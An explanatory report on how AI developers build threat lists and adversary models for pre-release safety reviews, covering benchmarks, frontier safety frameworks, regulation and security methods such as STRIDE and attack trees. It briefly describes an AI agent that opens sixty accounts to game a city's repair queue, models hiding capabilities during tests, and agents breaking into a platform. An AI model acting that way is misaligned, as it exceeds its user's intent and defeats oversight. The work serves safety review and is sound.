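# Threat Lists and Adversary Modeling in AI Safety Reviews Before Release

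## What are threat lists and adversary models?

A pre-release review is the set of tests and judgments a developer uses to decide whether to release an AI system, and with what safeguards. Reviewers usually work from a threat list, a fixed set of harms, abuses or dangerous capabilities that they check one by one. Security engineers often begin instead with adversary modeling, which means working out what intruders want, what resources they have, and which way into the software is easiest.

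In a small invented case, a city's website has a chatbot that tells residents when to put their bins out, answers questions about permits, and takes reports of broken streetlights. The city's software counts these reports to decide where to send the repair crew first.

A reviewer with a threat list works through it from the top. Each entry is a harm category, meaning a bad outcome such as the bot writing hate speech, explaining how to make a weapon, or giving out residents' personal data. For each category, the reviewer has a batch of test prompts and some idea of how many failures are too many.

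A reviewer who starts from the attacker asks who would bother. A teenager might, for the sake of a screenshot. A burglar might want to know who is away. A landlord with forty flats on one street would like the repair crew there every week, and he has tenants, cousins and a free afternoon in which to set up email accounts. What does the bot let him touch? The repair queue. What would it cost him? Almost nothing. (The reviewer with the list, for her part, will probably catch the hate speech that a colleague absorbed in landlords forgets to test.)

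Adversary modeling is one branch of threat modeling, which covers any structured way of working out what can go wrong with a system. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defense of something, such as a piece of data or a whole system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces the job to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough. An engineer can answer the second question by walking through a diagram of the system or by listing the valuables it holds. In adversary modeling, she starts with a threat actor, a person, group or AI agent that might cause the harm, and works out an attack route, the sequence of steps by which that actor reaches a harmful outcome. CISA's *Explore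 Terms*, a US government glossary, says an attacker can be an individual, a group, an organization or a government. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software on someone's behalf, are a later addition to the category.

The word "threat" has more than one meaning. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines it as an action that can cause harm, and adds that some security communities also use it for the actor. So two reviewers' "threat lists" can contain quite different things.

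### Lists of harms, of techniques and of actors

The networking company Cisco (2025) has separate lists in its AI security framework for technical threats to AI systems and for 25 categories of harmful content and safety. The separation makes sense because identifying a possible harm is different from identifying the techniques that could cause it.

A list of harms sets out what must not happen. For the city's bot, it would include the disclosure of personal data, but not who would want the data or how they would try to get it. Testers have to supply those details themselves, and the easiest attacker to assume is one person on one account who asks outright. Developers' own policies often omit the same details. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve developers. These are published policies that state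 which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the parts on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some were fairly exact. The start-up Magic, for example, described a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars of computing. Others were no more specific than "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several frameworks named the harm but no actor.

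Lists of attack techniques have the opposite gap. The best known is ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' tactics drawn from real incidents. Its sister catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI. As Zhang points out, such catalogues describe past attacks. They are more useful to an investigator after a break-in than to a reviewer who has to reason about people who have not acted yet. They omit techniques that nobody has used or been caught using. A reviewer also can't tell from them whether anyone would want to use a given technique on a city's streetlight bot.

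Other lists describe actors. The research organization RAND sorts attackers into five tiers, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. According to Zhang, the second tier describes a single skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adapts the tiers to people who use AI for cyberattacks, with low-skill, high-volume attackers at the bottom and nation-states at the top. This required some changes, because RAND's tiers describe people who steal a model from its developer, not people who use AI tools against third parties. A list of actors does not cover what each of them would do. A single scale of strength also seems to fit crowds poorly. The landlord's forty tenants have the headcount of a professional operation but the skills of amateurs, so it is not obvious which tier they belong in.

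### Novel attacks and coordinated attacks

An attack is novel to a given review if the reviewers had not considered its harm, its route or its actor. Even a trick that security engineers have known for twenty years counts as novel if none of the reviewers thought of it.

- The harm is new. The reviewers checked what the bot tells people and had no entry for what the city does with the reports it collects. The landlord's false reports send the crew to his street, and a crossing on the other side of town stays dark for a month.
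- The route is new, and it leads to a harm that was on the list. The bot properly refuses to tell testers who lives at number 12. But it will give anybody the next bin collection for any address, and mention that the resident has paused collections until the 20th. The burglar asks about every house on the street.
- The kind of actor is new. Suppose the reviewers did think of false streetlight reports, by pranksters. A resident then tells her AI agent to get the lamp outside her house fixed, and the agent, having worked out that the number of reports matters, opens sixty accounts. The reviewers had the harm and the route on file. They had not pictured this actor, whose owner meant no harm.

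Missing harms, routes and actors are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A missing harm needs a new category on the list, while a missing route needs different tests under an existing category. For a missing actor, it may be enough to rerun the old tests with different assumptions about volume and patience.

Coordination is a separate property. In a coordinated attack, several people, accounts or AI agents work together, so none of them has to do anything that looks dangerous on its own. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents, describes two real attacks in which many minor actions added up to harm. In one, antisemitic groups tagged pictures of portable ovens with the words "Jewish baby stroller". No such product exists, so Google's image search had no other matches for the phrase and ranked the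 ovens at the top. In the other, trolls used TikTok's reporting feature to flag videos by minority creators en masse. TikTok's moderation software sometimes removes a post once enough users have flagged it, whether or not it breaks a rule, and penalties grow with the number of flags even if the platform later clears the video.

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users steered into posting abuse in 2016, is a similar case. One person behind sixty accounts also counts as coordination. Sixty neighbors who each report the same dark street after a storm are not coordinating, because they have no common plan, although their reports might look the same in the log. An attack can be novel without being coordinated, as when the burglar acted alone and used a new route. It can also be coordinated without being novel, as when thousands of hijacked computers send a flood of junk traffic, which is a familiar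 attack.

### The stages of a pre-release review

Reviews vary widely in detail. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, describes a fairly complete one. Signatories commit to completing the whole process at least once before they place a model on the market. The process has five stages, counting the release decision separately.

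1. Choosing risks. The developer compiles a list of risks that could arise from the model, drawing on general types of risk and on past incidents, and keeps those that apply. It adds a fixed set that the code specifies for everyone, and writes scenarios for each risk.
2. Testing. Methods include question sets, benchmarks, trials with human participants, and red teams: people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.
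3. Judging the results. The developer estimates how probable and how severe each harm is, and compares the model with criteria that it has set out in its framework.
4. Adding safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds protections such as filters on what goes in and comes out, or tighter limits on access, and then assesses the risks again from the beginning.
5. Deciding on release. The developer goes ahead or holds back. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, includes the middle courses of delaying a release or changing its form.

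If nobody raises an attack at the first stage, it will usually get no test, score or safeguard. The main way to catch a missed attack before release is open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed. The EU code calls for open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behavior, but places it within the analysis of each risk the developer has already identified. Monitoring after release can add entries to the list for the next product.

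A successful attack after release does not prove that the reviewers overlooked it. They may have thought of the landlord but tested for him badly, or tested well and decided that the city could live with a few wasted repair trips. An attack is a miss in the strict sense only if they never considered it. A clean result also proves little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that a red team's make-up and instructions affect which risks it covers.

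### A difference of degree

Security engineers model adversaries, but like AI reviewers, they also use lists of threats. STRIDE, which Microsoft adopted in 2002, is named after the six known types of threat that engineers look for. Even methods that start from the attacker include prompts. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) describes Security Cards, a brainstorming deck of 42 cards about an attack's human impact and the adversary's motives, resources and methods. Each of the four suits has a category for the unusual, which leaves room for possibilities the other cards don't cover.

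Adversary modeling can also produce a threat list, in which case testers check the entries one by one, but each entry is based on an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names the actor, the malicious task, how the actor would use the model for it, and how harm would result. One capability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would make different use of software that finds security flaws automatically. The developer then keeps the profiles as a list, with a plan for updating it and an explanation of why its coverage is adequate.

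Developers can also combine the two methods in the other order, by modeling adversaries within a list of harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and works out how a threat actor could cause each one. This approach could well find new routes and new actors, but it is less likely to find a harm outside the list.

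The practical difference is in how a review handles a possible threat that matches no entry on the list. A review based on the list has no test budget or pass mark for that threat, while a review based on a model of the attacker can add it as a new entry. Most real reviews fall somewhere between these two approaches. Starting from the attacker can also make reviewers focus too narrowly, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto includes exaggerated attention to adversaries among the practices that undermine threat modeling.

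### Occasional and systematic misses

Every review misses something. The disputed question is whether reviews built on lists systematically miss novel attacks, and coordinated ones above all.

The natural measure is coverage, the share of real threats that a review considers, but it doesn't show which kinds of threat were missed. Suppose the city's bot faces 40 real threats, 30 from single users and 10 from coordinated groups. One team considers 24 of the single-user threats and 8 of the coordinated ones, while another considers all 30 of the single-user threats and only 2 of the coordinated ones. Both teams have considered 32 of the 40 threats, a coverage of 80%. The first team missed a fifth of each kind, and its misses look like ordinary oversights. The second team missed 8 of the 10 coordinated threats, which shows a blind spot for coordinated groups.

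A systematic miss, then, should belong to a pattern caused by the review method. Such misses should cluster in one kind of attack, recur when other teams review other products the same way, and persist when a team spends more hours on the same list. Reviewers with similar skill and the same amount of time who start from the attacker should also find noticeably more of the missed attacks. If they don't, the problem is that the attacks are hard to foresee, and replacing the list would not help.

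*Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming for generative AI, found that defense teams who know the listed risks in advance often strengthen the system against those specific risks, so red teamers learn less from testing the known categories. If so, the remaining weaknesses will tend to be outside the list. This suggests where to look for weaknesses but doesn't measure how many a review misses.

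It is hard to calculate what fraction of real threats a list covers because nobody knows the denominator, the total number of real threats. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes coverage in AI red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's whole "harm surface", and discusses the criticism that in-house teams favor the developer's harm categories over those that users might propose. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, represents coverage as a grid with risk categories as rows and nine categories of model ability as columns, where empty cells show what remains untested. The grid helps teams find neglected parts of the list, but it leaves out any risk that has no row, so a team could fill the entire grid for the city's bot without testing the repair queue.

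To substitute for the missing number, a researcher can score a review against a reference set of threats compiled by outsiders, or check later incidents against the review's list as it stood on the day of release. The reference set includes only threats that its compilers thought of, and the incident record includes only attacks that happened and were noticed. An attack made of many small, ordinary-looking acts can easily go unnoticed, so the incident record may undercount the attacks in dispute.

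## What do AI developers check before a release?

Most developers work from two lists. The longer one comes from safety benchmarks and covers what a model shouldn't say or help with, such as hate speech or bad medical advice. The shorter one comes from the developer's own safety framework and covers a few abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Harm categories in benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, has twelve harm categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialized advice. Specialized advice means advice on health, law, money and elections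 that a chatbot should not give.

Testers send prompts from every category to the system. Software judges whether each answer breaks the category's rules, and the results determine a grade from Poor to Excellent. If the city tested its chatbot this way, a request for the habits of the resident at number 12 would fall under privacy, and the chatbot should refuse it. The message "The streetlight outside number 14 is out" would not fall under any category. The chatbot should file the report and, judging from one conversation alone, should still do so the sixtieth time.

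Version 1.0 scores single exchanges of one prompt and one answer, which MLCommons acknowledges as a limit. A harm that shows up only across many conversations therefore can't lower the grade, whatever its category. This limit hardly matters to a buyer who wants to know which of two chatbots is more likely to write something vile.

### Capability domains in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks deal with much larger harms. Their entries are capability domains, areas of ability in which a strong enough model could help cause a disaster, and each domain has its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. Four domains recur:

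- Biological and chemical weapons. The "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a model that gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021.
- Cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold here includes automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Some developers track AI that speeds up AI research under this heading, while others give it a separate one.
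- Manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined twelve frameworks. Nine covered at least two of the four domains, and only Google DeepMind's covered all four.

The tests also differ from those in a benchmark. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI therefore does consider an attacker, but only after somebody has chosen the domain to test.

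### How a domain gets onto the list

OpenAI is unusually explicit about this choice. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with tests before each major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible. OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
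3. Severe. The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new. Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy would exist.

Three domains qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five more are "Research Categories", for which OpenAI promises further work on threat models and tests. They include a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, and its tendency to hide its capabilities during a test.

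The measurable criterion is useful because a framework is a set of if-then promises, and a developer needs a test result to know when to act on them. But the criterion also excludes risks that nobody doubts are severe. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Cohere, a Canadian developer, left out nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks for a similar reason: it considered the studies of their likelihood too immature. A risk without a good test stays off the list, and a developer then has less reason to build the test. OpenAI's Research Categories are at least a way to avoid this problem.

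The criterion also seems likely to exclude harms that depend on how people use a model rather than on how capable it is. Any chatbot of the last few years can write a convincing complaint about a streetlight, and there is no score at which this ability becomes dangerous. The landlord's results depend on how many accounts he has and how the city counts the reports, and a test of the model alone measures neither. OpenAI could presumably build a test with many accounts or agents and a simulated city, so such risks are measurable in principle, but the wording makes them harder to get onto the list than risks for which an exam already exists.

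Developers exclude some harms for reasons that have little to do with measurement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion and set the High threshold at the level of someone who could sway a whole country. The 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria, given its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. A harm that builds up slowly and could be undone with effort has difficulty meeting the fifth criterion. The fourth is easier to meet because it includes scale and cost, so an old trick that AI makes a thousand times cheaper could qualify as new. The landlord example does not meet the severity criterion, and a framework about catastrophes is right to exclude it.

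### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed what each of the twelve frameworks commits its developer to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% on one it barely acknowledges, and 100% on one where it could hardly do better. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

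The median score for risk identification was 16%, with scores ranging from 7% to OpenAI's 32%. Most developers named similar risk domains but didn't explain why they left others out. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. They scored 41% and 31% on risk modeling, which traces how a risk leads to harm.

No developer scored above 10% on finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, indicated that red teaming might turn up novel risks, and the chipmaker Nvidia mentioned that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve developers committed to a process for discovering new categories. None scored above 10% on feeding red teams' findings back into its risk models either. No published policy ensured that if a tester found an attack the reviewers had not considered, someone would add it to the list.

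These scores measure what developers promise in their frameworks. Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but SaferAI counted only what the frameworks contained, because an old research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. A company that scores zero for unknown risks may therefore still be looking for them. The scores can also make a developer look better than it is. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A poor process can also score well if it is clearly described, because the criteria are based on whether a process is present rather than how good it is.

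SaferAI also used its own standard, which comes from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the assessment, and colleagues. SaferAI describes the standard as aspirational, so a median of 16% is not like 16% in an exam that other people have passed. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. The gap between 17% and 23% probably doesn't mean much. The near-zero scores for unknown risks are more reliable, because it takes little judgment to see that all twelve documents lack the same thing.

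### The attackers developers have in mind

A framework can describe threat scenarios without describing an attacker. Zhang surveyed the policies in force on 21 April 2026 and found that four developers (Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker in the parts on weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic described several attackers for weapons but none for cyberattacks. The table condenses Zhang's quotations.

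| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person without subject expertise | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; small teams; teams with expert backing | None |
| Cohere | None | None |
| G42 | A person with introductory biology experience; a determined actor | A determined actor |
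| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Magic | Malicious non-experts and experts | A malicious expert; a talented undergraduate with time and money |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill, up to groups with extensive resources | Expert teams, as a yardstick for time and cost |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people and PhD-level experts | Low-skilled people, up to well-resourced experts |
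| Naver | None | None |
| Nvidia | None | None |
| OpenAI | Novices, experts, non-state groups, terrorists | Actors working alone; professional hackers |
| xAI | None | None |

The groups described here are small cells, expert teams and states. Nobody describes a large number of unskilled people with a shared plan, one person using sixty accounts, or a set of AI agents. The survey leaves out the sections on manipulation and loss of control, where such actors would fit better, so it can't show that developers never consider them. Leaving these actors out is reasonable enough for weapons, since recruiting many amateurs is not an obvious way to make nerve gas, but it is harder to defend for cyberattacks.

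Vague descriptions also make test results hard to interpret. Several of these policies call for realistic tests, but as Zhang argues, a test can only be realistic for a particular actor. If a model breaks into a practice server once in a hundred attempts, perhaps that shouldn't count as a success for a hobbyist who gives up after five tries. But an attacker with more money and time could make all hundred attempts, and so could a crowd in which everybody tries twice. Zhang proposes six attributes for specifying such actors in advance.

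The survey also covers only companies that publish a policy, and it does not include DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. After releasing such a model, the developer can't monitor accounts or withdraw the model, so an attacker it failed to consider beforehand is harder to deal with.

### The current frameworks

Most of these findings still hold for the three best-known developers, though two of them have revised their frameworks since SaferAI's assessment.

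SaferAI scored OpenAI's 2025 framework. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The 2025 version was still in use in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, for the first time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, but does not mention a search for unlisted risks.

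OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework said its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had thought of. The 2025 version replaces that workstream with a periodic review of the categories, and it asks for safeguards against "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. Limiting the safeguards to known vectors is reasonable, since engineers can't promise to block routes they don't know about, but it means the search for unknown routes has to happen separately.

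The same document does cover people with many accounts. OpenAI lists how many accounts a red team can create without detection as a possible check on safeguards, and it suggests monitoring aggregate patterns of use as well as single requests. Both would help against the landlord. But they are safeguards for the tracked domains, so they apply when someone uses sixty accounts to get help with a pathogen, and not necessarily when the harm comes from the use of many accounts itself.

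In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in Europe and California. Manipulation is back on this list, and the definition explicitly includes coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. The document sets out three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release will often suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand. That may well be right, because a campaign's coordination is visible in the accounts and not in the model. However, the pre-release review still has little to check in the category where coordinated groups are most prominent.

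Anthropic has changed its framework more since SaferAI scored version 2.2. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, so the blank in Zhang's survey still applies.

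The policy is now more specific about the team that might develop a novel weapon. It assumes the team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programs. The policy also considers malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive.

Anthropic has moved some of its reasoning about coverage into separate documents, which SaferAI's method would not count. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the formal claims in its case about misaligned AI. Few developers publicly claim that their list of dangers is long enough. This claim covers only misbehavior by the models themselves, so it does not address crowds of users.

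Anthropic's rules for customers cover coordinated deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used its model Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across four sections, on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns in October, only after investigators had seen such coordinated campaigns in use.

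According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) mainly adds earlier warning levels and stronger security against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The warning levels prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical threshold. They cover milder risks within certain existing domains and add no new domains. Google DeepMind (2025) had already described "systematic risk identification" as part of its assessments, but SaferAI found no process for discovering new domains in any framework, and this is probably still true of version 3.1.

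### What Europe and California require

Europe's code of practice obliges signatories to look beyond the named risks, while California's law does not.

Signing the code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Every signatory must assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks, including those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then assess the ones they decide are "systemic", which broadly means that the risks arise from the most capable models and could do damage on a large scale.

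This requires developers to search for risks, and false reports that disrupt a country's emergency services could plausibly be among them. But the search starts from types of harm, and the developer decides which ones qualify. OpenAI's governance framework, which the company describes as the public summary of what the code requires, lists only the four named risks. The company may have considered other risks and rejected them, or discussed them in the fuller version that goes to regulators.

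California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition does not include manipulation, and the law has no equivalent of the European search for further risks.

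Two parts of that definition fit coordinated attacks badly. Thousands of small acts over several months may not count as a single incident, although a lawyer could argue that one campaign is one incident. And the cyberattack clause doesn't apply if each person involved is directing a chatbot by hand, because a human is overseeing every step.

Developers may promise more than the law requires, but SaferAI notes that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. What counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that commits in writing to an open-ended search for new risks takes on a liability that a company with a short list of risks avoids.

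## How is an adversary model built?

Teams usually build an adversary model with existing methods, most of which come from ordinary software security and are older than today's AI chatbots. A team can start from a diagram of the system, an attacker's goal, an imaginary person, or a deck of cards.

### Starting from a diagram

Shevchenko and colleagues call STRIDE the most mature of these methods, although attackers play a small part in it. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended that every product team at Microsoft use STRIDE during the design phase.

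Engineers first draw a data flow diagram, which shows who exchanges data with the system, where the data goes, and where the system's boundaries are. For the city's chatbot, the diagram would show residents, the bot, a database of reports and the repair queue, with arrows between them. The engineers then search the diagram for STRIDE's six types of threat.

| Threat type | Meaning | In the city's chatbot |
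|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | The landlord files reports under his neighbors' names |
| Tampering | Changing data or code | An intruder reorders the repair queue |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | A user denies sending a false report, and the city has no log |
| Information disclosure | Giving data to someone with no right to it | The bot tells a burglar who has paused their bin collections |
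| Denial of service | Using up what the service needs to run | Junk messages keep residents from getting through |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing something without authorization | A user gets the bot to approve his own permit |

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a version called "STRIDE per element", in which engineers work through the diagram one part at a time. A diagram with ten parts produces up to 60 questions, which is manageable, but the number of threats grows quickly as systems get more complicated.

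So STRIDE is partly a threat list. Microsoft chose this structure because it used to ask its engineers to brainstorm and found that they did much better with some structure. The entries are broader than the harm categories in an AI benchmark, since "tampering" covers any data in any system. They also overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* points out that someone who gains extra privileges may go on to tamper with data. The overlap does little harm, because engineers get two chances to notice a threat that fits two types.

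A threat that fits none of the types is more of a problem. Suppose the landlord persuades forty real tenants to report a working streetlight, each from their own account and under their own name. Nobody is spoofing anyone or breaking in. An engineer could stretch "tampering" to cover false reports, but she probably wouldn't see a reason to until she had thought of the landlord. Also, if the diagram stops at the bot and leaves out the repair queue, nobody will ask any of the six questions about the queue.

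### Starting from a goal

An attack tree starts with one goal an attacker might have and works backward to the ways of achieving it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The root of the tree is the goal of opening the safe, and it has four branches: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it will open easily later. The root is an "OR" node because any one of the four is enough. Learning the combination has branches of its own. One is eavesdropping, which is an "AND" node because it works only if the attacker is listening and the owner says the combination aloud.

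The team then researches a value for each endpoint of the tree. The value can be as simple as "possible" or "impossible", but costs are more informative. At an AND node the costs add up, because the attacker must pay for every step. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, because the attacker needs only one. The figure at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack.

The team can use the attack tree to test defenses on paper. Making one attack more expensive raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next-cheapest attack. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the bribe might cost $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, the price of hiring thugs to threaten them.

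Trees can also show that people are worrying about the wrong branch. Users of the email encryption program PGP used to argue about how long an encryption key should be. Schneier's tree for reading someone's encrypted mail included routes that were much easier than breaking the key and that a longer key would not block, such as recording what the victim types.

The costs in an attack tree depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on server security, points out that these costs may be based on hiring people for each task. A skilled intruder can do the work himself, so hours may be a better measure than dollars. The book recommends modeling as many types of attacker as the team realistically needs. Attackers also differ in the risks they will take. According to Schneier, bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail, but organized criminals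 will risk prison.

Schneier advises building an attack tree by listing every attack on the goal that one can think of, giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this, possibly for months. He concedes that the team may still forget an attack. The method also starts from a goal, so a team that can't imagine anyone caring about the order of streetlight repairs won't draw a tree for it.

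### Starting from a person

Persona non Grata is a way to find those goals. Software designers have long written personas, detailed descriptions of imaginary users, to remind themselves whom they are designing for. A persona non grata is an imaginary user whom nobody wants. In *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, Cleland-Huang (2014) explains why the technique is needed, using the example of a system that holds people's health and financial records. The danger to such a system is so obvious that teams often do only a cursory analysis and write generic security requirements.

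Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, breaks the method into four parts and illustrates them with a man called Mike:

1. Motivation. Mike installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town as a contractor. He later applied for a job with the town, which turned him down, and he wants revenge.
2. Goals. He wants raw sewage to leak into parks and rivers, and he wants the leaks to look like malfunctions, so that the public blames the town and his old employer.
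3. Skills and other assets. He knows the control computers and radio protocols well and can get hold of the specialized equipment.
4. Misuse cases, the steps he could take. He steals a computer and a radio from his former employer, sets up a fake pumping station, turns off the alarms, and orders the real stations to release sewage.

Mike illustrates the format well but not foresight, because Mead based him on a man who had done all this in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. The method is most useful before there is a real case to copy. Students who applied it to a fleet of drones invented an angry engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, an activist, and a world-famous hacker in search of recognition. Mead also lists laughs among the possible motives. This matters for public chatbots, because a team that considers only money and revenge will overlook many of the people who abuse them.

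Each of these personas describes one person. A team could write one for a crowd, but it would have to think of doing so itself, because the format has a field for Mike's grievance but none for the number of people like him.

The Security Cards are better in this respect. *Security and Privacy Threat Discovery Cards* (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013) has questions on most of its motivation cards about what "kind of individual or group" might target the system, with examples beside them. The deck has 42 cards, including four blank ones for a team to fill in.

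University of Washington's *The Security Cards* (2013) sets out a classroom exercise that a product team could borrow:

1. Somebody describes the system, without any security analysis.
2. Groups of three or four people read at least one card from each of the four suits.
3. They sort the human impact cards by relevance to the system, then the motivations, the resources and the methods, with seven to ten minutes for each suit.
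4. They go back over all four suits, and some groups explain their order to the rest.

The cards have no correct order. One participant may rank a card high because the attack is likely, another because it would do a lot of damage, and the exercise is meant to make them argue about it. The participants then use the motivations they ranked highest to build profiles of likely attackers, and work out what resources each attacker would have and how he would use them.

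For the city's bot, a group might rank "Access or Convenience" high among the motivations, since the landlord wants a public service and the bot is the easiest way to get more of it. One example on the "Power or Influence" card is the ability to mobilize a large volunteer force, so a group that considered the two cards together would be close to thinking of the forty tenants. But the group might instead rank "Power or Influence" last, because the card's other examples are governments and religious leaders, and so miss the idea even with both cards in front of them.

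How well these methods perform in practice is a separate question, and researchers have tested several of them against each other.

### What records of past attacks add

Imagined attackers may be implausible, which catalogues of real attacks can help correct. Security teams use one such catalogue, MITRE's ATT&CK, to imitate known intruders, plan red-team exercises and look for gaps in their defenses. A team with an attack tree can use these catalogues to check whether anyone has carried out a given step and to find steps it has left out.

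Catalogues can also take a lot of time for little return. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy respects ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and similar lists, but reports that her consulting clients find them slow to learn and that engineers who spend an afternoon with one keep arriving at threats they already knew about. Her firm promotes a shorter alternative, PHANTOM-B, which fits on a wallet card, so she has an interest in making this complaint, but it is plausible.

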